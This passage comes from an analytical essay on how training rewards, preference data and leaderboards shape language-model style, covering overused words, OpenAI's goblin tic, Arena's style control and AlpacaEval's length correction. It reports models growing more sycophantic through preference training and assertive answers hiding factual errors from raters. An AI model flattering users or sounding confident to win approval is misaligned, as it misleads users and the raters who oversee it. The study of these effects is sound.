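There is better evidence that the tone of an answer can influence raters. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. Hidden instructions told the models to write more or less assertively, or in simpler or more complex language. Crowdworkers then marked any errors, with instructions to check factual claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table gives the percentage of answers that each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

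| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Less assertive | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| More assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simpler | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| More complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers missed most of the errors in every style except the less assertive one. Assertive answers had the second most errors, after the simpler ones, but the crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in them. Complex language had no significant effect on how many factual errors they marked, but it made answers seem less repetitive than they were. The percentages are rough because the researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style and can't be considered neutral judges of their own hypothesis.

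Other participants, who gave each answer an overall score, tended to give higher scores to answers that seemed more assertive (a correlation of 0.68) or more complex (0.53). Good answers may also sound more assertive, so the correlations don't show whether assertiveness itself raised the scores. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. They call this evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality, but only preliminary evidence, because the models also differed in other ways.

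These results make it plausible that hurried raters rewarded impressive vocabulary, but they don't show it, because Hosking and colleagues varied the overall tone of an answer rather than individual words.

### Overuse without human raters

Both explanations assume that the habit started with raters' choices. But Llama's Instruct version had also been through supervised fine-tuning. Juzek and Ward set fine-tuning aside because nobody had shown that it contributes to overuse. More recent evidence makes that decision harder to justify.

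Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models to pick any word, and 46% of their answers were "serendipity". The study also put the question to successive versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. The base version never answered "serendipity" in 199 attempts. After supervised fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14%, even though the word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million examples used at that stage. Preference training then cut the figure to 7%, and reinforcement learning cut it to 2%. This shows that a model can acquire a favourite word before preference training begins, although picking a single word is a different task from writing an abstract, and two smaller models never answered "serendipity" at any stage.

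Even a habit that appears during preference training may not come from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined a smaller OLMo 3 model whose sycophancy, or tendency to agree with users, more than doubled at this stage. No human rater chose the preferred answers in the data the paper describes. In 125,000 pairs, the larger model's answer was treated as preferred and the smaller model's as rejected. In another 125,000, a GPT judge chose the preferred answer. Training on only the first set produced more sycophancy than training on only the second. A similar process could make a word more common if large models use it more than small ones do, although the study didn't test this.

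The same uncertainty applies to larger patterns, such as "not X, but Y". Boggia thinks RLHF is probably the decisive cause of this pattern, but he relies partly on the first "delve" study and acknowledges that he is extending a finding about words to a construction.

### What evidence would decide between them

The most direct evidence would be the original preference data. Researchers could find pairs of similar answers in which only one contained "underscore" and count how often raters chose the answer with the word. A rate of 90% would mean that raters strongly favoured the word, while 52% would mean that training had amplified a slight preference. A rate indistinguishable from 50% would suggest that the overuse had another cause.

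Without those records, researchers could still learn a lot by training open models. They could count the words after each stage, as Parikh did, and check whether the reward model favors them more than people's choices justify. They could also train on the same choices with different values of β, which sets the strength of the penalty. Training would be enlarging the raters' preference if the words became much more common as the penalty weakened, and reproducing it if their frequency stayed close to what the raters' choices implied.

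Comparisons between companies are harder to interpret. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) ranked the words that models overuse when they continue news sentences. The English rankings for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku were similar (correlation 0.85), but those for GPT and Gemini were much less similar (0.46). The companies may have hired raters with different tastes, given them different instructions or used different example answers.

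GPT-4.1-mini also overused verbs meaning "emphasise" in 24 of the 34 languages. A local variety of English can't explain that by itself, though Juzek suggests that models may carry preferences learned mainly from English feedback into other languages. Many of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so young raters may have been passing on an existing change in the language.

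Large commercial developers don't disclose enough for outsiders to test these possibilities. Juzek and Ward point out that the companies obscure how they collect feedback and that many of the datasets are not public. Outsiders would need to know where the raters lived, how old they were, what instructions they had and how long they spent on each answer. Recruiting similar people now can only partly replace that information, because they may already know "delve" as an AI word.

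## How a training reward put goblins into ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) draws on records that only the company has to explain why ChatGPT had begun to fill its metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, including "sensible little goblin" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

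### From complaints to one personality

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to check for both. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The company didn't find this especially alarming.

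A few months later, the habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities at the time, each with its own system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions:

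$$\frac{66.7}{2.5} \approx 27$$

Its share of the goblin mentions was therefore about 27 times its share of the responses. The other responses made up 97.5% of the total and had 33.3% of the mentions, a ratio of 0.34. An average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as an average one of the others.

Something other than training could explain these ratios. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games, and an instruction to be playful invites odd metaphors. The change from one model to the next is better evidence that training was responsible. Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which goblin mentions under Nerdy rose by 3,881.4%, or about fortyfold, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Unless the prompt or the users changed a great deal in those months, the model must have changed. Mentions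 also rose under the "Quirky" (737.3%) and "Cynical" (452.9%) personalities, but barely changed or fell slightly under "Professional" and "Efficient".

### What the reward favoured

OpenAI suspected the part of reinforcement learning that taught its models to follow personality instructions. It used Codex, its coding tool, to help compare answers that a model had written during training. Answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" were compared with answers to the same task that contained neither, so that a question about folklore, for example, wouldn't distort the results. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give higher scores to the answers with creatures. It did so in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

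The 76.2% is a share of datasets, not the size of an increase in score. A dataset whose answers average 7.0 points without creature words and 7.1 with them would count the same as one where the averages are 5 and 9, so the figure doesn't measure how strongly the reward favoured goblins.

OpenAI doesn't state how many datasets it audited. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with the reward favouring the creature words in 16 of them. If the reward had no bias for or against the words, and each dataset was equally likely to come out either way, it would have favoured them in 16 or more of 21 datasets only about 1.3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation even with so few datasets, although the calculation assumes that the datasets were independent.

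The comparison is weaker evidence that the words themselves caused the higher scores. An answer with a goblin in it may also have had more jokes and a lighter tone, which the Nerdy reward was supposed to encourage. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" in the same answer and scoring it again, but it reports no such test. The distinction matters less for the model's habits, because training makes a word more common even if it only appears alongside whatever raises the score.

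### How goblins spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, so OpenAI still had to explain why goblins appeared in other answers. It tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the prompt, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions with the prompt rose from 20 to 60 per 1,000 answers, mentions without it might have risen from 1 to 3. The same network writes both kinds of answer, and an adjustment that makes a word more likely after one prompt can make it more likely after others.

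OpenAI cautiously concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. The personality chart doesn't fully support this, because goblin mentions grew far more under Nerdy than under any other personality. The chart covers users' conversations rather than training samples, and the instructions for Professional and Efficient may have discouraged metaphors of any kind, but OpenAI doesn't reconcile the two results. It also doesn't report training a model without the Nerdy reward to see whether the goblins still increased, so some other part of training could have raised both rates.

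OpenAI also describes a way for the habit to pass from one round of training to the next:

1. A reward favours playful answers.
2. Some of the favoured answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers reuse those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. Fine-tuning makes the model still more likely to use the word.

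Fine-tuning only teaches a model to match its examples, so the increase in goblins must come from high-scoring answers mentioning them more often. Suppose goblins appear in 1% of a model's answers but in 2% of the high-scoring ones that developers keep. Fine-tuning on those answers would bring the next model to about 2%, and repeating the same selection would bring the model after that to about 4%. If developers stored the examples without the Nerdy prompt, the next model would learn to mention goblins to everyone.

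GPT-5.5 provides some evidence for this loop. OpenAI searched the model's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did when the Nerdy personality was off. But GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may still have been in use. The increase could have come from the reward, the reused answers or both, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

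### The fixes

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Since two-thirds of the mentions of goblins came from it, this would have removed most of them from GPT-5.4's answers without changing the model. For later training, the company removed the reward signal and filtered out data containing creature words.

These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. When employees tested it in Codex, they immediately noticed its habit of mentioning goblins, so OpenAI added an instruction to the tool's prompt. The instruction, quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins" and goes on to ban other animals and creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. Such an instruction suppresses the words without changing what the model has learned. OpenAI also published a command that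 lets users start Codex without the instruction.

### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI reported how much the habit grew but not how common it was. A 175% rise could be from 4 to 11 mentions per million answers or from 4 to 11 per thousand. OpenAI also didn't report the size of the rewards, the number of fine-tuning examples with creature words, or results for any model trained after the fixes.

The missing rates make it hard for outsiders to check the account. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong published shortly before OpenAI's account, described an attempt to reproduce the habit. The author asked five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 what they would want to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure, ten times each. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 mentioned goblins once each and the newer models never did, which the author took as evidence that RLHF was not the cause. But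 if a model mentions goblins in one answer out of 200, ten answers will contain none about 95% of the time. Questions about fantasy are also a poor test of a habit that appears in metaphors on unrelated subjects, such as ovens.

OpenAI doesn't say who or what produced the Nerdy scores. Mother Jones attributes them to human evaluators, while Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Northeastern Global News that they probably came from user feedback. The goblins may have begun with raters' taste, which Juzek and Ward suspect is also behind "delve", or with a model acting as judge.

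It is also unclear whether the reward was biased away from readers' preferences. OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" can be charming, and some people who chose Nerdy may have enjoyed the goblins. To find out, OpenAI would have had to show these users the same answer with and without the goblin and compare their choices with the reward's scores.

### Elias in the lighthouse

Researchers outside the companies can examine the training data of open models, but seldom the rewards. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) tried to trace a habit in fiction this way. They gave four models five versions of the request "Write a story", such as "Tell me a story", and collected 1,000 stories per version from each model, 20,000 in all. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of them and a character called Elias in 26.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse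 Keeper's Secret".

Hamilton and Mimno listed the 11 most common names, professions and places, and found at least one of them in 88.3% of the stories. The most common name was Elias in stories by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Mara in those by GPT-5.4-Mini, and Elara in those by OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. Claude rarely used any of the three names but mentioned lighthouses most often.

OLMo 3's developers publish its training data, so the researchers could search it for the words. They used a classifier to pick out the fiction. The table gives uses per million words for four of the 11.

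| Word | Recent novels | Fiction in OLMo's pretraining data | Fiction in its later training data | Stories OLMo wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |
| mayor | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 | 272 |

The two names are much more common in the later training data than in novels, which suggests that OLMo picked them up from that data. "Lighthouse" is less than twice as common in that data as in novels, yet OLMo used it almost 200 times as often as it appears in the data. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the data contained any of the 11 words, and some of those may have nothing to do with lighthouses, since a story with a mayor or a baker also counts.

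Learning from so few examples is possible. A larger OLMo model came to use "serendipity" often after the word appeared in a tiny fraction of its fine-tuning examples. But Hamilton and Mimno say that the frequency of the words in the training data can't explain the pattern. Many of the stories in OLMo's later training data are fan fiction or contain adult material, and they suggest that preference training may have taught the model to avoid copyrighted characters and sex. Harmless stories about lighthouse keepers would then be among the few left to imitate. They leave this idea for future work.

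The words were more common in the stories used for the last stages of training. They appeared in 3.0% of the stories for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those for direct preference optimisation and 10.9% of those for reinforcement learning. However, the researchers counted only the preferred answer in each preference pair, while preference optimisation learns from the difference between the two answers. If Elias was just as common in the rejected stories, the pairs would not have taught the model to favour the name.

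*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) describes this work as an "end-to-end attribution" of the pattern to its source documents. That goes too far, because Hamilton and Mimno didn't retrain the model without the 3,053 stories to see whether the lighthouses disappeared. Even if they had, data from one open model wouldn't explain why models from three other companies tell similar stories. The researchers think all four probably learned from similar preference data, but the other companies don't publish theirs.

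Mozo Quesada and colleagues have stronger evidence on what happens when developers ban overused words. They had 20 models write stories in four languages and measured how often two randomly chosen characters in a model's stories shared a name. The average was 7.3%. Banning 20 common names cut it by about 5 percentage points, but the models came to favour other names. Gemma 3, which had favoured Tiber, switched to Hemlock. Llama 3.3 70B had rarely named its characters, but under the ban it used Zorvath 78 times in about 200 stories, and its rate rose from 2.8% to 8.1%. A method that kept a running count of names and avoided those already used often reduced the average to 0.4%. The study restricted models that were already trained, so it doesn't show how OpenAI's filtering of training data will turn out, but a developer who checks only for goblins could miss whatever replaces them.

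Some faults of style can't be found by searching for a particular word. At a meeting with developers in January 2026, someone told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that users found GPT-5.2's writing "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. "I think we just screwed that up," he replied, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He blamed priorities rather than a faulty reward, saying OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering and had neglected writing.

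## Separating style from substance in human votes: Arena's style control

OpenAI never reported whether ChatGPT users liked its goblins. For some other features of style, researchers can study users' votes on Arena, a site that has used them to rank models since 2023. In August 2024, Arena began to estimate how the models would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting, a method it calls style control. The site started as Chatbot Arena, a project of the LMSYS research group at Berkeley, became a company called LMArena in 2025, and is now called Arena.

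### From votes to scores

A user types a prompt and sees two answers side by side, without the models' names. The user votes for one or declares a tie, and Arena then reveals the names. Votes cast after the reveal don't count, according to Contrary Research. Hiding the names keeps a company's reputation from swaying voters, although a regular user may still recognise a model by its writing style.

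Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, with one score for each language model rather than one for each answer, and finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. This is fairer than counting wins, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena then multiplies the scores by 400 and adds 1,000, which it describes as a purely cosmetic step to put them in the range of chess ratings.

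A single score can't show why a model wins. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the post that introduced style control, imagines one model that gives accurate but terse answers and another that is less accurate but writes long, well-formatted ones. The two could end up with the same score. To separate these strengths, LMSYS added style features to the formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

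Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the scores of the two models. Each $z$ measures how much more of a style feature A's answer has than B's, and each $\gamma$ measures how much that feature helps an answer win. The four features are length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. The regression estimates the model scores and the style coefficients together from the votes.

It can do this because the gap in length between two models varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose a wordy model beats a terse one 60% of the time when its answer is one unit longer, but 54% of the time when the answers are equally long. In log-odds, the regression would split the 0.405 that corresponds to 60% into 0.156 for the difference between the models, which corresponds to 54%, and 0.249 for the extra length. In practice, the regression estimates one length coefficient from all the votes, so it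 assumes that extra length helps every model equally, whatever the prompt.

### How long is longer?

An extra 20 tokens matter more in a short answer than in a long one, so LMSYS divides the difference in length by the total:

$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

If A has 520 tokens and B has 500, the result is 20 / 1,020, or about 0.02. If A has 40 and B has 20, it is 20 / 60, or about 0.33. An answer twice as long as its rival always gets 0.33, whether it has 40 tokens or 4,000. (AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, rescales the difference in another way.)

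LMSYS treats headers, bold phrases and lists the same way, which works less well for small counts. The formula in the post gives 1, the highest possible value, when one response has a single bold phrase and the other has none. It also gives 1 when the counts are 40 and none. A reader would hardly notice a single bold phrase, so the measure may understate how much voters respond to heavy formatting.

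Each feature is then normalised again, in a way the post doesn't define. Normalisation usually means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so one unit is one standard deviation. If the standard deviation of the length measure were 0.33, for example, an answer twice as long as its rival would be about one unit longer.

### The results of August 2024

LMSYS ran the regression with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone.

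| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If two models had equal scores and their answers matched on the other features, an answer one unit longer would win $1 / (1 + e^{-0.249})$, or about 56%, of the time. An answer with one more unit of lists would win about 51% of the time. Length was therefore by far the most important of the four features.

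The coefficient for lists fell by almost three-quarters when LMSYS added length to the regression. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the earlier coefficient included some of length's effect on votes. The length coefficient may likewise include some of the effect of thoroughness, which the regression doesn't measure.

The correction changed some models' ranks a great deal. Ties are common in this ranking, so several models can share a place.

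| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2-mini were tied for sixth place before style control and 14 places apart after it. Ranks exaggerate such changes, because when many models have similar scores, a small correction can move one of them past several others. LMSYS writes that Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but its overall rank didn't change, though it moved from fourth to third on a separate list for hard prompts.

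Claude 3 Opus gained more from controlling for formatting alone than from controlling for both formatting and length. This may be because longer answers tend to contain more lists, so a regression that omits length attributes some of its effect to lists. It would then raise the score of a model that writes plainly formatted answers of ordinary length as if those answers were also short.

LMSYS begins its post by asking why GPT-4o-mini did so well and Claude so badly when "anecdotal experience suggests otherwise". The corrected ranking agrees better with that experience. The agreement only weakly supports the method, because LMSYS was looking for an explanation of a ranking that already seemed wrong.

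### Adding tone

Length and formatting are only a small part of what people mean by style. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (LMArena, 2025) added the number of emojis and the tone of the answers to the style controls. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the answering model's tone in each conversation into one of five classes, from very negative to very positive.

Neutral answers lost to very positive ones 64% of the time, to positive ones 59%, and to very negative ones 54%. Arena thinks the very negative answers' wins reflect prompts such as "Roast me", where a polite answer would miss the point. Merely negative answers lost to every other class.

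The 64% is a raw win rate, so it includes the effects of anything else that goes with an enthusiastic tone. LMArena had noticed that newer models were more expressive, and newer models may also give better answers. In the full regression, which controls for the models' scores, length and formatting, the coefficients were 0.029 for very positive and −0.026 for neutral, a gap of about 0.054. A 64% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.56, about ten times that gap. The comparison is rough because the units of the tone coefficients are unclear, but most of the advantage probably comes from something other than tone. Emojis made almost no difference in the regression (−0.004).

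One of LMArena's examples shows how tone and quality can go together. A user asks how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. The answer that LMArena presents as negative in tone includes a remark that the user did not need to specify that Sally is a girl, and it wrongly gives the number of sisters as seven instead of one. A voter could reject this answer because it is rude or because it is wrong.

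With tone in the regression, Grok-3 and a version of Meta's Llama 4 dropped in the ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

### The Llama 4 episode

The Llama 4 entry was called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. After users questioned its results, LMArena said in an April 2025 statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to add the version of Maverick that Meta had released on Hugging Face, and changed its rules.

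The problem was that the leaderboard ranked a different model from the one developers downloaded, not that the model was trained to please people, which is ordinary practice and most of what RLHF does. The episode also exposed a weakness in style control, which originally corrected only for length and formatting, so a model could still gain votes with a cheerful tone. LMArena's later control for tone reduced that advantage, but voters may respond to many other features that the regression doesn't measure.

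Companies can also adapt to voters without training on their votes, by testing several versions of a model and releasing the most popular. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from about two million battles and found that Arena let some companies do this in private and withhold the scores of the versions they dropped. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

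Choosing the highest-scoring of several variants can raise a score even if the variants are equally good. Suppose the scores of 27 equally good variants each have a standard error of 5 points. The highest score would, on average, be about 10 points too high by luck alone. If the variants also differ in style, choosing the winner selects the style that voters like best, much as a reward model would.

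Singh and colleagues also trained models with different amounts of Arena data. Increasing the share of that data from none to 70% raised the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. They conclude that access to the data encourages companies to fit their models to Arena instead of improving them in general. But a model that learns from many people's questions may become better at answering them, and the test doesn't separate that improvement from a more popular style. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

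Arena has since met some of these objections. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a company that wants a model ranked before release to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the company releases a different one, Arena removes the entry until it can test the new version. Arena also labels anonymously tested models "preliminary" until they have received enough votes after release. But companies may still test several variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit each company to, for example, three variants at a time.

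### The leaderboards in 2026

Style control began as an option and later became the default. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) starts in July 2025 and doesn't record the switch, which suggests it happened earlier. By August 2025, Arena had made an exception for its search leaderboard, which ranks models that look things up on the web, because it had noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently. It made the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking the default there while it studied the question. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page that tracks the results, labels the style-controlled text ranking of 28 October 2026 the "default view".

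In 2026 Arena released the full history of its rankings. Four of its leaderboards have versions with and without style control: text, vision (questions about images), search and document (questions about uploaded files). The leaderboards for web development and for making or editing images and video have only one version.

The search exception casts some doubt on the assumption that one length coefficient suits every prompt. If the value of length differs between search and chat, it probably also differs between a request for a recipe and a request for the date of an event. A single coefficient would then correct too much for some prompts and too little for others.

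### What the length coefficient measures

Other votes show a similar pattern. Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers, periodically asks users of its own chat application to compare two answers in the middle of a conversation. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) shows that, in the raw results, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. When Scale AI controlled for length, formatting and loading time together, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

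Scale AI also found that users preferred answers that took longer to load. It suggests that people may associate a wait with more careful thought, but warns that the regression may have left out another factor that explains the pattern. Presumably few people want a slower answer for its own sake, so a positive coefficient for a feature, including length, doesn't prove that people like it.

LMSYS gives the example of a model that works through a reasoning problem step by step, which makes its answer longer and also more likely to be right. Even if voters reward only correctness, the regression will attribute some of the model's wins to length, and the correction would then penalise the model for reasoning well. The correction can also be too small. If weak answers tend to ramble, their losses will lower the length coefficient.

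Arena publishes some of its votes, so outsiders can examine the problem. Liu (2026) tried to predict the winner in 98,000 text battles from 11 simple features, including the number of words, paragraphs and bold phrases, and a score for flattery. Given one winning and one losing case at random, his model ranked the winning one higher 65.6% of the time. Flattery made no significant difference.

Better models may write longer answers, so Liu looked separately at battles between models with overall win rates within five percentage points of each other. His figure fell to 58.5%, and the coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14. Much of the apparent benefit of length had come from stronger models beating weaker ones. Arena's regression already accounts for differences in model strength because it includes the models' scores.

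Liu concludes that formatting decides the winner when two models are evenly matched. A figure of 58.5% is too close to 50% to support that. His comparison also controls only for the models' average strength, not for the quality of each answer. One of two evenly matched models can still give a much better answer to a particular prompt, and that answer may have more paragraphs because it covers more.

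Arena could settle the matter for formatting with an experiment that removes bold type and headers from a random half of the answers before users see them, leaving the words unchanged. Length is harder to test because shortening an answer usually removes content. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials, but the work on tone the following year again relied on ordinary votes.

### Should a ranking leave style out?

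Even a perfect estimate of style's effect wouldn't show whether a ranking should remove that effect. LMSYS concedes that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation.

The best reason to remove style's effect on the ranking is that style is often easy to change. Someone who finds a capable model too terse can ask it for longer answers, but asking a weak model to reason better won't help much. A ranking with style control is therefore more useful to a developer who plans to set the style, but some habits persist despite instructions, as GPT-4.1's em dashes did.

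If padding wins votes, an uncorrected ranking also gives companies a reason to pad their models' answers, and everyone who uses those models has to read the result. With style control, a model gains nothing from longer answers that win only as often as their extra length would predict. Style control can also raise a model that loses votes because of how its answers are presented. In Scale AI's tests, OpenAI's o3 often returned text without formatting, which put it at a disadvantage in an interface that displays bold type and headings. Controlling for formatting alone moved it from ninth place to fifth.

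However, most people use a model without customizing it, so answers that are hard to read give them a worse experience even when the reasoning is good. Headings help readers find the right part of a long answer, and a worked example takes up space because it explains something. A correction for length penalizes a useful example and an empty introduction at the same rate.

Some features are safer to correct for than others. When Arena began turning some ordinary conversations into battles, it found that voters in them favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. In May 2026 it added a term to the regression for each of these biases, as it had for length. Few people would object to correcting for position, because an answer is no better for being on the left, but correcting for length may remove part of what makes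 an answer good.

It is also hard to decide when to stop adding controls. Controls for emojis and tone followed those for length and formatting, and a researcher could go on to add sentence length, vocabulary and clarity. With enough controls, the ranking would no longer reflect most of what distinguishes good writing from bad. That might be acceptable for arithmetic, but it would leave very little to judge in a poem or a wedding speech.

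Voters' preference for longer answers can serve as a human baseline for models, though it isn't itself a stylistic bias. Suppose an LLM judge chose between the same pairs of answers, and the same regression gave it a length coefficient of 0.5, twice the human one. With everything else equal, the judge would pick an answer one unit longer about 62% of the time, compared with 56% for people. The connection between length and substance would matter less in this comparison, because the judge and the voters would have read the same answers.

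Arena publishes both rankings and so avoids choosing between them, although most visitors probably look only at the default. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025) proposes rating models separately on each quality, such as factual accuracy, instead of correcting a single rating afterwards. This considerably improved evaluations by LLM judges, especially on accuracy, but did not significantly improve those by crowdworkers. People who miss an error when comparing whole answers may also miss it when asked only about accuracy.

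### One ranking for many readers

Both of Arena's rankings average over everyone who votes, so a length coefficient of 0.249 could mean that half the voters have a coefficient of about 0.5 and the other half don't care about length.

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, ranked models separately for each of 115 people who had voted at least 25 times, out of 13,383 users in an early collection of Arena votes. They measured the correlation between each person's ranking and the overall one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With the Bradley–Terry model, the average correlation was 0.04, and 57% of the users were below 0.1. With Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts the scores a little after each vote, the average was 0.43. They conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

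There are too few votes to support such a strong conclusion. The users entered an average of 59 different prompts each, and the collection covers 20 models. At one vote per prompt, each model would appear in only about six of a typical user's battles. If every user preferred one model to another 60% of the time and compared the two five times, the weaker model would still win most of the battles for about 32% of users. Many users' rankings would therefore differ from the overall ranking even if they all had the same preferences.

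The gap between the two methods also suggests that chance had a large effect. The Bradley–Terry model can give a very high or very low score to a model that has won or lost all of its few battles. Elo starts every model at the same score and changes it gradually, so a few lucky wins have less effect. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Elo hides real differences by smoothing each user's scores toward the overall ranking. But they calculated each user's Elo scores from that user's votes alone, so the gradual changes keep those scores close to one another without pulling them toward the overall ranking. The 0.43 is therefore better evidence that users share some preferences than the 0.04 is that they don't.

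The researchers also tried to predict each user's scores from the topics and writing style of the user's prompts. Their predictions had less error than simply using the average user's scores as the prediction, by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry. If the improvement is real, the differences between users are not all due to chance. However, the researchers tested the predictions on only 18 users and chose the models' design by how well it worked on those same 18, so the results look better than they would on new users.

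A fairer test would divide each person's votes in half and calculate a ranking from each half. If a person's two rankings matched each other more closely than they matched other people's, the differences in taste would be real. The same method could show whether some people consistently choose short answers. Neither of Arena's rankings suits them, because the ordinary one favours length as much as the average voter does, and the style-controlled one gives a model no credit for being brief.

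## Correcting a model judge for length: AlpacaEval

Collecting votes, as Arena does, is too slow and expensive for developers who want to test every new version of a model. AlpacaEval, a benchmark released in 2023, uses a language model in place of the voters. The model under test answers 805 instructions, and an LLM judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. In the original version, GPT-4 judged the answers against those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo is both judge and baseline, and the judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, a full run takes less than three minutes and costs under $10.

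The developers collected four human judgments on each of about 650 pairs of answers and compared them with the choices of several LLM judges. When one answer was more than 30 characters longer than the other, people chose it 64% of the time and the original GPT-4 judge chose it only slightly more often, 68% of the time. When only one answer contained a list, people chose it 61% of the time and the judge 69%. A rule that always picked the longer answer agreed with the human majority 62.2% of the time, almost as often as one person agreed with the majority of the others (65.7%). But the human judgments came from just 16 crowdworkers, and the developers suspect that the way the work was organised led them to prefer longer answers.

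The developers at first left the bias alone because people seemed to share it. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, a model could climb it by writing longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) proposed a correction, which became the default.

### How the correction works

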